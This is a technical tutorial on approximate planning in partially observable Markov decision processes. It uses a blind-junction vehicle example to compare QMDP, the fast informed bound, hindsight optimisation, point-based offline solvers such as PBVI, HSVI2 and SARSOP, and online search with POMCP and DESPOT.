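At the blind junction, as before, this vehicle goes at once and collides 20% of the time. Raising the collision penalty from 100 to a million would not change this, because the planner leaves the "occupied" state out of its calculation. The vehicle will not look first either, because a planner that treats its best guess as fact assigns no value to a sensor reading.

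Open-loop planning takes the whole belief into account. The planner picks a fixed sequence of actions that does best on average over the possible states:

$$V_{\text{OL}}(b) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \sum_s b_t(s)\,R(s,a_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief that the transition function predicts for step $t$ without observations. With 9 actions and four steps there are 9<sup>4</sup> = 6,561 action sequences, compared with 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> histories when each step can also produce any of 100 observations. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon. Hauskrecht (2011) notes in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best sequence is NP-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite discounted horizon, and concludes that the exact open-loop solution is usually not a very useful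 approximation.

An open-loop plan fixes its sequence of actions in advance, so the vehicle cannot use what it sees to decide whether to go. At the junction, going is worth −12, and looking first lowers this to −13 because looking carries a penalty of 1. Looking and then taking the detour is worth −1. The best open-loop plan is therefore to take the detour at once, for a value of 0.

Designers usually reduce this loss by replanning. The system carries out the first action, updates its belief with whatever it observes, and computes a new sequence. Hauskrecht proved that a controller that chooses among a set of fixed strategies again at every step, using its updated belief, never does worse than one that picks a single strategy and sticks to it. In his tests on a simulated maze of 20 rooms, with six strategies that each repeat a single action forever, choosing again at every step gave clearly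 better control. Replanning doesn't help the vehicle at the junction, though, because its first action is the detour, which ends the episode.

### Planning as if the state will be revealed

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP averages the MDP's action values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

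$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

$Q_{\text{MDP}}$ needs the same MDP solution as certainty equivalence, plus $|A||S|$ multiplications per decision, or 900 in the example above. Unlike certainty equivalence, it takes unlikely dangers into account when choosing the current action. But it assumes that the system will know the state exactly from the next step onward.

A vehicle that could see the state would go if the junction were clear, for a reward of +10, and otherwise take the detour, for 0. QMDP calculates its scores from these two rewards.

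| Action | Score if clear | Score if occupied | Average at 80% clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Look | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 10 | −100 | −12 |

QMDP chooses to wait because it scores both waiting and looking as if either would fully reveal the state by the next step, and waiting has the smaller penalty. Waiting reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 80%, the scores stay the same, and the vehicle waits again. After 100 steps it has lost 50 points without crossing or leaving. The error at each step is small, since QMDP's best score is only 0.5 below the 8 points that a vehicle that already knew the state would expect, but the vehicle loses that half point at every step.

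QMDP does look if the designer removes the wait action, and it keeps looking until the probability that the junction is occupied falls below 1% or rises above 90%. With the 85% sensor, it stops when "clear" readings lead by two or "occupied" readings lead by three. This policy is worth 4.27, close to the optimum of 4.47, and has a 0.62% chance of a collision. Hauskrecht points out that a QMDP controller can choose investigative actions in this way, even though a planner that could see the state would never choose one.

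However, QMDP's score for looking does not depend on how accurate the sensor is. A sensor that is right only 65% of the time is not worth using, but QMDP still gives looking a score of 7. The vehicle then looks 19 times on average, and its expected value is −11.7, about as bad as going at once.

QMDP can also fail without stalling. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) constructs a problem with two hidden contexts that rarely change. Two actions each give a reward of 1 when they match the context, but they reveal nothing about it. A third gives no reward but identifies the context with 85% accuracy. QMDP never uses the third action, so it guesses at every step and averages a reward of 0.500 per step, compared with 0.722 for the best policy. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) derives conditions under which solvers of this kind are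 provably suboptimal. It traces the failures to the same cause, which is that a planner assigns no value to gaining information if it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step. The paper concludes that such solvers are unsuitable when a robot must gather information at several resolutions within a limited budget.

Hindsight optimisation assumes even more knowledge. The planner samples $K$ complete futures, or scenarios. Each one fixes a starting state drawn from the belief and the outcome of every later chance event. For each possible first action, the planner finds the best continuation in each scenario separately and averages the results:

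$$Q_{\text{HO}}(b,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R(s_k,a) + \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_{k,t},a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_k$ is the starting state in scenario $k$, and $s_{k,t}$ is the state that the chosen actions lead to at step $t$. Each decision requires solving $K|A|$ deterministic planning problems. Only the first action has to be the same in every scenario, so later actions can exploit unforeseeable events. If another driver might brake in three seconds, QMDP treats the driver's current state as known but uses only the probability of braking, while hindsight optimisation plans each continuation as if it were already known whether the driver will brake. At the junction, only the readings are left to chance, so hindsight optimisation gives the same average scores as QMDP and the vehicle waits.

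Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) applied the method to problems with visible states and uncertain action outcomes in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*. On many problems, their planner beat several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, which ignores the probabilities and replans when something unexpected happens. They also gave examples where hindsight goes wrong. The method requires solving many planning problems, and Yoon, Ruml and colleagues call it "computationally very expensive" in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*.

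The scenarios are independent once the first action is fixed, so processor cores can work on them in parallel. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for driving. Its planner chooses among nine macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of basic actions treated as one choice. Each macro-action lasts two seconds and combines one of three reference paths with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Over an eight-second horizon, each scenario's tree has at most 7,381 nodes, because it does not branch on observations. A scenario includes the future path of every other road user, so nothing in it is random, and QMDP and hindsight optimisation are therefore the same calculation here.

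### Learning the state one step late

Hauskrecht's fast informed bound, or FIB, makes partial use of the observations. It keeps one value for each pair of a state and an action:

$$\alpha_a(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \max_{a'} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,O(o \mid s',a)\,\alpha_{a'}(s')$$

The score of action $a$ is then $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_a(s)$, as in QMDP. Unlike in QMDP, the planner must choose the next action, $a'$, knowing the previous state $s$ and the observation $o$ but not the new state $s'$. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) describes this as seeing the state with a delay of one step. A sweep takes about $|A|^2|S|^2|\Omega|$ multiplications, which is still polynomial in the size of the problem. With 100 states, 9 actions and 100 observations, that is 81 million, or 900 times as many as QMDP needs.

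The delay matters only if the state changes in the meantime. A car hidden at the junction stays where it is, so learning about it one step late is as good as learning about it now. FIB therefore gives the same scores as QMDP at the junction, and the vehicle still waits forever.

FIB improves on QMDP when the state is less stable, but sometimes not enough to change the decision. Krale and colleagues show this with a small guessing game. The agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for naming the right one. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Its best option is to guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP values waiting at 0.95 because it assumes the agent will then know the state. FIB assumes the agent will learn which state it was in before waiting, which is still correct 80% of the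 time, so it values waiting at 0.76. Both values exceed 0.5, so an agent using either method waits.

### Bounds from above and below

The values these methods compute are mostly known to be either too high or too low, which makes them useful even where the methods choose poor actions. The exact Bellman equation lets the planner choose a different next action for each observation. An open-loop plan must use the same next action for all observations, so its value cannot exceed the true one. FIB lets the choice depend on the previous state as well as the observation, and QMDP lets it depend on the next state. Each extra piece of information can raise the value but never lower it. Hauskrecht proved this ordering and showed that the update formulas differ only in where the maximum is placed among the sums.

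| Method | What the next action may depend on | Value at the junction | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop plan | Only the number of steps taken | 0 | $\lvert A\rvert^H\lvert S\rvert^2$ in total |
| Exact belief planning | The observations so far | 4.47 | Exponential in the horizon in the worst case |
| FIB | The observation and the previous state | 7.5 | $\lvert A\rvert^2\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert\Omega\rvert$ per sweep |
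| QMDP | The next state | 7.5 | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^2$ per sweep |
| Hindsight optimisation | The state and all future chance events | 7.5 | $K\lvert A\rvert$ planning problems per decision |

The hindsight optimisation bound holds on average over the samples, so an estimate from an unlucky draw can fall below the true value. Certainty equivalence gives no bound in either direction. At the junction it predicts +10, which is too high, but if "occupied" were slightly more likely than "clear", it would predict 0 even if looking were worth more.

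The bounds can be very loose. In the repeated version of the tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true value of the starting belief is about 19.4, but QMDP's bound is 189. FIB's bound is lower, at 87.2, because it assumes the agent learns the tiger's new position one step late. Krale and colleagues extended the delay to two steps, which lowered the bound to 49.6, and a further refinement lowered it to 40.5.

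A solver that has both an upper and a lower bound can discard actions without computing their exact values. At the junction, going immediately is worth −12 and the open-loop lower bound is 0, so the planner can rule out going and consider only looking and waiting. The gap between the bounds also limits how much a policy can lose. Hauskrecht showed that if the two bounds never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, a controller that looks one step ahead using either of them comes within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of the best value. With $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 21 times $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is useful only when the bounds are tight.

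Krale and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds are worth computing. They used SARSOP, an offline solver that narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound and normally starts from FIB. On a small maintenance problem, starting from the two-step delay bound cut solving time from 616 seconds to 106. On two of the largest problems, the tighter bound took so long to compute that plain FIB gave better results at first.

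A planner can also use these values at the end of a short search. It follows actions and observations exactly for a few steps and applies QMDP only to the beliefs it reaches. Tan and Xu proved that the error in the resulting value shrinks at least in proportion to $\gamma^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of steps searched. In their two-context problem, two steps of search raised the average reward from 0.500 to 0.717, but when the sensor was right only 65% of the time, even three steps were too few for the planner to use the sensor. The junction needs more search because there is no discounting. With five steps the vehicle still waits, since each step removes only half a point from the inflated value of waiting. With six it looks, and from then on it follows the best policy.

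### Paying the planner to reduce uncertainty

The usual repair for a planner that never seeks information is to reward it for becoming more certain. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, in bits. It is 0 when the system knows the state and 1 for a fair coin. The designer adds a bonus for the expected drop in entropy to the score of each action:

$$\lambda\Big[H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,H(b')\Big]$$

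The weight $\lambda$ is the reward per bit of uncertainty removed, and it is hard to choose. The vehicle at the junction starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and one look removes 0.26 bits on average. If the designer adds the bonus to QMDP with $\lambda = 5$, looking scores 8.3 and waiting scores 7.5, so the vehicle looks. If the reading is "clear", the next look would remove only about 0.07 bits, which adds a bonus of 0.35. Looking scores 0.5 less than waiting before the bonus is added, so the vehicle goes back to waiting forever.

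The vehicle crosses only if the bonus weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 37 per bit, nearly four times the reward for a successful crossing. At that weight it looks too often, and the policy is worth 3.3 instead of 4.47. The bonus makes looking more attractive, but QMDP still overvalues waiting, so the vehicle becomes sure enough to cross only when the bonus is very large.

A bonus for reducing entropy also rewards useless information. Suppose the state includes whether a parked van is locked, with even odds, and the vehicle can find out for certain by accepting a penalty of 1. Checking removes one bit of entropy, which earns a bonus of 5 when $\lambda = 5$. Looking at the junction earns only 1.3, so the vehicle checks the van first. If the irrelevant fact keeps changing and the designer measures the drop in entropy from just before each reading to just after it, the vehicle can collect the bonus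 indefinitely.

Tan and Xu's analysis helps explain why entropy is a poor guide. For problems whose values vary smoothly, they bound the one-step loss from QMDP by the spread of the belief over the features that affect the value, multiplied by how sharply the value curves. Uncertainty about anything else adds nothing to the loss, however many bits it contains. A designer can limit the bonus to facts that matter for the task, which would stop the vehicle from checking the van. But the vehicle that waits after one "clear" reading would still wait, because its only uncertainty is about the junction itself.

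### When these approximations lose little

QMDP assumes that information arrives without effort, so it does well when that is nearly true. Suppose the vehicle's sensor is always on, and waiting returns the same 85% reading as looking. QMDP then waits until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by three. This policy is worth 5.73, compared with 5.81 for the best policy, which stops at a lead of two. QMDP also has fewer collisions, 0.11% against 0.60%, because it overvalues waiting and so collects more readings than it needs.

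Tan and Xu found the same pattern in a version of the tiger problem where every action returns a reading. QMDP matched the best possible return of 4.586, and the more elaborate planners they tried came within 0.06 of it. Aircraft collision avoidance has a similar structure, since surveillance reports keep arriving whatever the pilot does. ACAS X weights its action values by the belief, much as QMDP does.

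A hidden fact that never changes, such as the weight of a robot's load, also causes little loss if ordinary operation soon reveals it. Tan and Xu bound the loss in this case by $4\gamma V_{\max}\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\rho$ is the chance of misidentifying the fact and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. This guarantee is weak, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is useful only when $\rho$ is below one in 360.

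Even certainty equivalence loses nothing in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where the state changes linearly, the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalties grow with the square of the error and of the control effort. A robot arm making small corrections around a planned path roughly fits this description. Although the uncertainty never disappears, the best action depends only on the mean of the belief, because the spread lowers the score of every action by the same amount. The control inputs also don't affect how accurately the sensors locate the system, so acting differently would provide no extra information.

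Outside that class, certainty equivalence and open-loop replanning work well only if the system can also undo its mistakes. A warehouse robot that turns into the wrong aisle can correct itself at the next reading and loses a few seconds. At the junction, even with the sensor always on, certainty equivalence still crosses immediately and collides 20% of the time, and open-loop replanning still takes the detour, because both commit to a final action before the readings arrive. If the vehicle could turn back from the detour, open-loop replanning would work there too, since the vehicle could set off, receive a few "clear" readings and return to cross. Certainty equivalence would remain dangerous however good the later readings were, because the vehicle cannot undo a collision.

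## How can a policy be computed before deployment?

An offline solver computes a policy before the system runs, so the running system only has to track its belief and look up an action. The solver can take hours, whereas a moving vehicle may have a tenth of a second to choose an action. The most successful offline solvers apply the full Bellman equation, with a separate continuation for each observation, but only at a sample of beliefs. This works because the optimal value has a simple shape, so a plan computed at one belief can be used at others.

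### Alpha-vectors

One plan for the blind junction is to look once, then go if the result is "clear" and take the detour if it is "occupied". This plan is worth 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5 if the junction is clear and 0.15 × (−100) − 1 = −16 if it is occupied. These two numbers form the plan's alpha-vector, which lists its expected total reward from each possible state. The vehicle doesn't know the state, so it takes an average of the two values, weighted by its belief. If *p* is the probability that the junction is occupied, the plan is worth 7.5 − 23.5*p*, which is a straight line in *p*. At *p* = 0.2 it gives 2.8, as before.

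Every plan has such a line, and over a finite horizon there are finitely many plans. The optimal value at a belief is the value of the best plan there:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_t} \sum_s \alpha(s)\, b(s)$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the set of alpha-vectors with $t$ decisions left. The highest of several straight lines is itself made of straight pieces, and its slope can only increase from left to right, so the value is piecewise linear and convex. With more than two states, flat surfaces take the place of the lines. At the junction with two decisions left, only three plans are ever best:

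| Plan | Value if clear | Value if occupied | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −100 | below 2.9% |
| Look, then go only on "clear" | 7.5 | −16 | between 2.9% and 31.9% |
| Take the detour | 0 | 0 | above 31.9% |

The solver stores each plan's first action with the plan's vector, so the set of vectors is also a policy. The system multiplies its belief by every vector and takes the action stored with the vector that gives the highest result.

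### Exact value iteration

Exact value iteration builds these sets backwards from the last decision. To make a new vector, the solver picks an action $a$ and, for each observation $o$, a vector $\alpha_o$ from the previous set to serve as the continuation:

$$\alpha(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s',a)\, \alpha_o(s')$$

If the previous set has $n$ vectors, there are $n^{|\Omega|}$ ways to assign one to each observation. With $|A|$ possible actions, one step can therefore turn $n$ vectors into $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$. For 9 actions and 100 observations, the first set has 9 vectors and the second can have 9<sup>101</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup>.

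Most of these vectors are useless, because at every belief some other plan is at least as good. At the junction, only 11 of the 67 billion five-step plans are best at any belief. A solver can prune the rest, but in general it has to solve a linear programme to test each vector. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states.

### Point-based value iteration

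Point-based value iteration, or PBVI, computes vectors only for a sample of beliefs. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe a family of such methods, which share the following steps:

1. The solver starts with the belief that the system will have when it is switched on, and a deliberately low estimate of the value.
2. At each sampled belief, it considers every action. For each observation that might follow, it computes the next belief and finds the existing vector with the highest value there. It combines these into one new vector per action, using the formula above, and keeps only the vector that is best at the sampled belief. This operation is a backup.
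3. After several rounds of backups, it adds new beliefs to the sample by simulating actions and observations from the old ones. The original version tries each action once from each belief and keeps the result farthest from the beliefs it already has.
4. It repeats the backups on the larger sample until the policy is good enough or time runs out.

The number of vectors cannot exceed the number of sampled beliefs. With 100 states, 9 actions, 100 observations and 100 vectors, a round of backups takes roughly 900 million multiplications, or about a second on a modern processor.

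The best policy can reach five beliefs at the junction, in which the probability of "occupied" is 0.8%, 4.2%, 20%, 59% and 89%. If the solver samples these five, its value estimate at the starting belief rises with each round of backups exactly as in the full calculation, and it never stores more than five vectors. If it samples only the starting belief of 20%, it chooses the detour instead of looking. Going is a bad choice at 20%, so the solver doesn't store a vector for going, and without that vector it can't account for the benefit of looking first and then going if the junction is probably clear.

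The choice of beliefs matters even more in large problems. Pineau and colleagues tested several selection methods on Tag, an 870-state problem in which a robot hunts for a person who moves away from it. The policy did not improve even with more than 4,000 beliefs drawn at random from the whole belief space. With 256 beliefs chosen for their likelihood and estimated error, the robot caught the person every time. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) instead saves time by backing up only a random subset of the sampled beliefs in each round. Because one backup often improves the value at many nearby beliefs, this subset is enough to improve the value at every sampled belief.

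Pineau and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. If every reachable belief lies within a distance $\delta$ of a sampled one, adding up the absolute differences in probability, the value is wrong by at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is weak in practice. With a discount factor of 0.95, $\delta$ must be below 0.05 for the bound to improve on the trivial limit, which is the difference between the best and worst conceivable total rewards. On Tag, performance levelled off at about 250 beliefs, but the related error estimate that the solver used to choose beliefs did not fall below the trivial limit until the solver had more than 870.

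### What HSVI2 and SARSOP add

*Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes HSVI2, the second version of heuristic search value iteration, which uses an upper and a lower bound to decide which beliefs to sample. The alpha-vectors provide the lower bound, since each is the value of a plan the system could follow. The upper bound is a set of beliefs with optimistic values, initialized from the fast informed bound.

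HSVI2 searches outwards from the starting belief. At each belief, it chooses the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, then moves to the resulting belief. Discounting multiplies the effect of a gap at depth $t$ on the starting belief's value by $\gamma^t$, so the solver allows wider gaps at greater depths and stops descending when the gap is narrow enough. It then goes back along the path, updating both bounds at each belief.

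Following the action with the highest upper bound is self-correcting, because updates lower bounds that are too optimistic. At the junction, waiting starts with an upper bound of 7.5 and looking with 7, which is why QMDP waits forever. Each time the solver updates the starting belief, the bound for waiting drops by 0.5 and the bound for looking by 0.15. After two updates, looking has the higher bound, 6.7 against 6.5, so the solver explores it instead.

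PBVI and HSVI2 sample from all the beliefs that some sequence of actions could reach, but a good policy visits few of these. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) tries to sample only near the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. Identifying these exactly would require solving the problem first, so SARSOP refines an estimate of them as it runs. It groups beliefs by their entropy and initial upper bound, and predicts the value of a new belief from the average of its group. It searches deeper along a path if the prediction suggests that this would raise the lower bound at the starting belief.

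SARSOP also discards more beliefs and vectors. When the bounds rule out an action at some belief, it deletes every sampled belief that follows from that action. It then deletes any vector that others outperform near all the remaining sampled beliefs, even if that vector would be best elsewhere. Backups take a large share of the running time and get slower as the set of vectors grows, so a smaller set speeds up the whole computation.

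### The record on Tag

In Tag, the robot always knows where it is on a map of 29 cells but sees the person only when they share a cell. Each move has a reward of −1. An attempt to tag the person earns 10 if they are in the same cell and loses 10 otherwise. Kurniawati illustrates the early progress of offline solvers with their times on this problem: PBVI took about 50 hours, HSVI2 took 2 hours to find a better policy, and SARSOP took 6 seconds to find a still better one. These are historical figures from different computers, so they compare the solvers only roughly.

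| Solver | Computer | Planning time | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | 1.3 seconds | −16.6 |
| PBVI, 2003 version | Similar to the next row | 50 hours | −9.18 |
| HSVI, first version | 850 MHz Pentium III | 2.8 hours | −6.37 |
| PBVI, improved choice of beliefs | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | 2.5 hours | −6.75 |
| HSVI2, stopped early | 2.66 GHz Intel PC | 6 seconds | −7.43 |
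| HSVI2, full run | 2.66 GHz Intel PC | 2 hours | −6.40 |
| SARSOP | 2.66 GHz Intel PC | 6 seconds | −6.13 |

Kurniawati and colleagues ran HSVI2 and SARSOP on the same machine, so their comparison is fair. The 2 hours was their time limit, though, and HSVI2 already had a better policy than the 2003 version of PBVI after 6 seconds. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) compares PBVI with the first version of HSVI on apparently similar computers. HSVI matched PBVI's 50-hour result in 39 seconds, which suggests that better sampling contributed far more than faster hardware. The extra reward also mattered in practice, because the robot caught the person in 59% of runs with the PBVI policy and in all runs with the final HSVI policy.

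On RockSample, however, where a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting, SARSOP took 400 seconds to reach the reward that HSVI2 reached in 250. HSVI2 computes a vector's entries only for states with non-zero probability, which saves a lot of computation when the rover's position is always known.

### Offline solvers in 2025 and 2026

SARSOP is still in regular use. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it for near-optimal baselines, and *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) applies it off the shelf to a problem in which part of the state is visible. SARSOP has handled a version of RockSample with over 100,000 states.

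Memory is a major obstacle to solving much larger problems, because every alpha-vector has one entry per state. RockSample with a 20 by 20 grid and 20 rocks has over 400 million states, so one vector takes more than 3 gigabytes at double precision. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) solved this version offline by replacing each vector with a small neural network that estimates the plan's value from any given state. The solver trains each network on simulated outcomes, without listing the states. However, it loses the guaranteed lower bound, because a network's estimate can be too high.

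Simulation time is another obstacle. A point-based backup needs the transition and observation probabilities at every state. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) describes computing them all as impractical when the state space is large and the model is slow to run.

### Policies that engineers can check

A finite-state controller is a policy in the form of a graph. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines which node comes next. The best policy for the junction is a controller with five nodes in a row: go, look, look, look, take the detour. The vehicle no longer needs to calculate probabilities. It starts at the middle node and moves one node towards "go" after each "clear" reading and one node towards the detour after each "occupied" reading.

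Engineers can analyse such a controller before installing it. They can calculate its chances of crossing and of colliding by solving a small set of linear equations. They can also test it against a model that the solver did not use. In a model where the parked van makes every later reading repeat the first, the controller collides 3% of the time instead of 0.60%, and its value falls from 4.47 to 1.8. An online planner has no finished policy to analyse, so engineers would have to run the planner at every step of every test.

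*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) presents POMCGS, a solver that builds controllers for large problems with this kind of checking in mind. It simulates possible futures and merges nodes whose beliefs are nearly the same, turning the tree of futures into a graph. At the junction, a "clear" and an "occupied" reading cancel, so the solver would merge nodes that differ only by such a pair.

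Pineau and colleagues used simulation to test a policy for a robot that had to find a patient in a nursing home and deliver a message, with a penalty of 100 for delivering it to an empty spot. They ran PBVI until its policy found the patient in 99% of simulated trials, then tested the policy in a separate robot simulator that did not follow the planning model's assumptions. The robot's movements were less predictable there and it did not always know its position, but it still completed the task. The QMDP policy failed in the same building. The robot almost reached the end of a corridor, turned back, and stopped at a junction where the remaining possibilities favored every direction equally.

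Execution is fast too. The improved PBVI policy for Tag has 203 vectors, so choosing an action takes at most about 177,000 multiplications, which take well under a millisecond. A finite-state controller chooses an action with a single lookup. ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, also relies on values computed in advance.

### What the bounds cover

HSVI2 and SARSOP compute a lower bound on the value of their policy and an upper bound on the best possible value. If these bounds are 4.3 and 4.6 at the starting belief, the policy falls short of the best possible value by at most 0.3. This guarantee holds whenever the solver stops, so a designer can decide whether a smaller gap is worth more computing time.

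On hard problems the gap often stays wide. Kurniawati notes that solvers usually stop before reaching the target gap on realistic robotics problems. *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-based POMDP Planning* (2014) lists 33 benchmark problems that at least one of the solvers it compares could not solve near-optimally in a 1,000-second run. A policy may still be good when the gap is wide, because the upper bound may be loose. Smith and Simmons saw this on a maze problem, where HSVI2 quickly found what looked like a near-optimal policy but could not confirm it.

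The gap is also the wrong measure of safety, because it bounds the reward that the policy gives up, not the probability of a collision. Both bounds assume that the model is right, so the solver can close the gap completely even if the model omits the parked van.

### Beliefs that the solver did not expect

How well a precomputed policy works depends on which beliefs the solver sampled. Sometimes the vectors also work for other starting beliefs. The five vectors for the junction, computed for a vehicle that starts at 20%, are also optimal for one that starts at 50%. But if a solver concentrates on the beliefs that a good policy would reach, the resulting policy can be dangerous at other beliefs. Suppose the designer expects vehicles to arrive 99% sure that the junction is clear. The best policy is then to go at once, so the solver needs to consider only the starting belief. If it keeps only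 the vector it needs there, it stores only "go". If fog then lowers a vehicle's confidence to 80%, the vehicle still goes, because the policy contains no other action, and it has a one-in-five chance of a collision.

Kurniawati and colleagues recognised a milder form of this problem, in which an approximate policy may drift slightly away from the sampled beliefs into a region where its values are poor. SARSOP therefore deletes a vector only if another one beats it throughout a small neighbourhood of each sampled belief. This protects against small deviations but not against the larger ones that fog can cause. Designers can add more starting beliefs to the sample if they think of them in advance, but this takes more computation and memory.

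Changes in the world cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a new road layout or a degraded sensor changes the transition or observation function and the solver has to start again. A controller also needs an arrow for every observation it might receive, so POMCGS has to sort continuous sensor readings into a limited number of groups beforehand. If the system reaches a part of the graph that POMCGS did not finish, it repeats the single action with the best worst-case reward. You et al. suggest that a system with computing power to spare would do better to switch to an online solver that plans from the current belief.

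## How can a planner search from its current belief while it runs?

An online solver makes a new plan from the current belief at each step, so nobody has to predict that belief in advance. In the fog example, it would start from the belief of 80% clear and could work out that looking first is better. But it has to make each plan on the road, perhaps in a tenth of a second.

The planner searches ahead from the current belief and picks an action. The system carries out that action, receives a real observation and updates its belief using Bayes' rule or an approximation of it. Then the planner searches again from the new belief.

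The planner searches a belief tree rooted at its current belief. Each belief has a branch for every action, and each action has a branch for every observation that might follow. The planner cuts the tree off at some depth and estimates the value of each belief there, often by simulating a simple default policy. It then uses the Bellman equation to work back to the root. With 9 actions and 100 observations, the fourth level alone has 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> beliefs, so a practical planner builds only a small part of the tree. It also avoids exact belief updates inside the tree, since each one can take time quadratic in the number of states (Ye, Somani and colleagues, *DESPOT*, 2016).

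### POMCP

Silver and Veness introduced partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, in 2010. It needs a simulator of the system and a set of particles to represent the current belief. It repeats the following steps until time runs out:

1. It draws one state from the particles and treats it as the true state for this simulation only.
2. It chooses an action at the current node, using the formula below.
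3. The simulator returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The search follows the branch for that action and observation, and stores the new state there as a particle.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a node that is not yet in the tree. It adds this node and estimates the remaining reward with a rollout, which means simulating a default policy from there on.
5. It goes back along the path. For each action it took, it adds the reward that followed to a running average.

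At the end, the planner returns the action with the highest average at the root. Within the tree, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises an upper confidence bound:

$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Here $h$ is the history leading to the node, $Q(h,a)$ is the average reward after taking $a$ there, $N(h)$ is the number of simulations through the node, and $N(h,a)$ is the number that took $a$. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 simulations at the junction, the search has tried going 10 times, with an average reward of −12, taking the detour 30 times, with an average of 0, and looking 60 times, with an average of 2. With $c = 10$, the three bounds are −5.2, 3.9 and 4.8, so the search tries looking again. With $c = 100$, they are 56, 39 and 30, so it tries going again despite its low average.

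Each simulation has a definite state, but the choice of action depends only on the history, so the search, unlike hindsight optimisation, cannot exploit facts that the vehicle would not have. The simulations also produce the right beliefs without applying Bayes' rule. Of those in which the vehicle looks and reads "clear", about 4.2% started from an occupied junction, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

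Averaging is a weakness because it includes the bad choices the search made while exploring. At the junction, a rollout that picks randomly among the four actions is worth −6.75, so the first estimates for looking are around −7.75, compared with 0 for the detour. The estimate for looking becomes fair only after many simulations have included it and shown that the vehicle should go when readings are "clear" and take the detour when they are "occupied".

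Ye and colleagues built a small problem on which POMCP does badly. A person crosses a dark bridge with ten positions, at a penalty of 1 per step, and can call for rescue at a penalty of 20 plus 1 for every position already covered. The person observes nothing on the way, and there are fewer than 3<sup>11</sup> = 177,147 plans to compare. The best plan is to keep walking, for an average discounted reward of −7.40. POMCP scored −20 because its rollouts called for rescue immediately, which made calling near the start look best. POMCP does converge to the best action on problems with finitely many states and observations, but Coquelin and Munos showed that, in the worst case, the number of simulations its search rule needs grows as a tower of exponentials.

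### DESPOT

In 2013, Somani, Ye, Hsu and Lee published DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree), a planner that thins the tree in a different way. Like hindsight optimisation, it draws $K$ scenarios before the search starts. Each scenario fixes the starting state and a random number for every future step, so within a scenario, any sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of states and observations.

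The tree keeps every action but only the observations that occur in at least one of the $K$ scenarios, so each sequence of actions can end in at most $K$ nodes. With 9 actions, depth 4 and $K = 64$, the last level has at most 9<sup>4</sup> × 64 = 419,904 nodes, compared with 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> in the full tree.

Hindsight optimisation solves each scenario separately, but DESPOT puts them all in one tree. Scenarios with the same actions and observations so far share a node, and the planner must choose one action for all of them. At the junction, a node reached by a "clear" reading usually contains a few scenarios in which a car is coming, which lower the estimated value of going.

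Even 420,000 nodes may be too many to build in a tenth of a second, so the planner adds them gradually. It uses upper and lower bounds to choose its path down the tree, much as HSVI2 does. After $N$ passes, the tree has at most about $N(D+K)$ nodes, where $D$ is the maximum depth.

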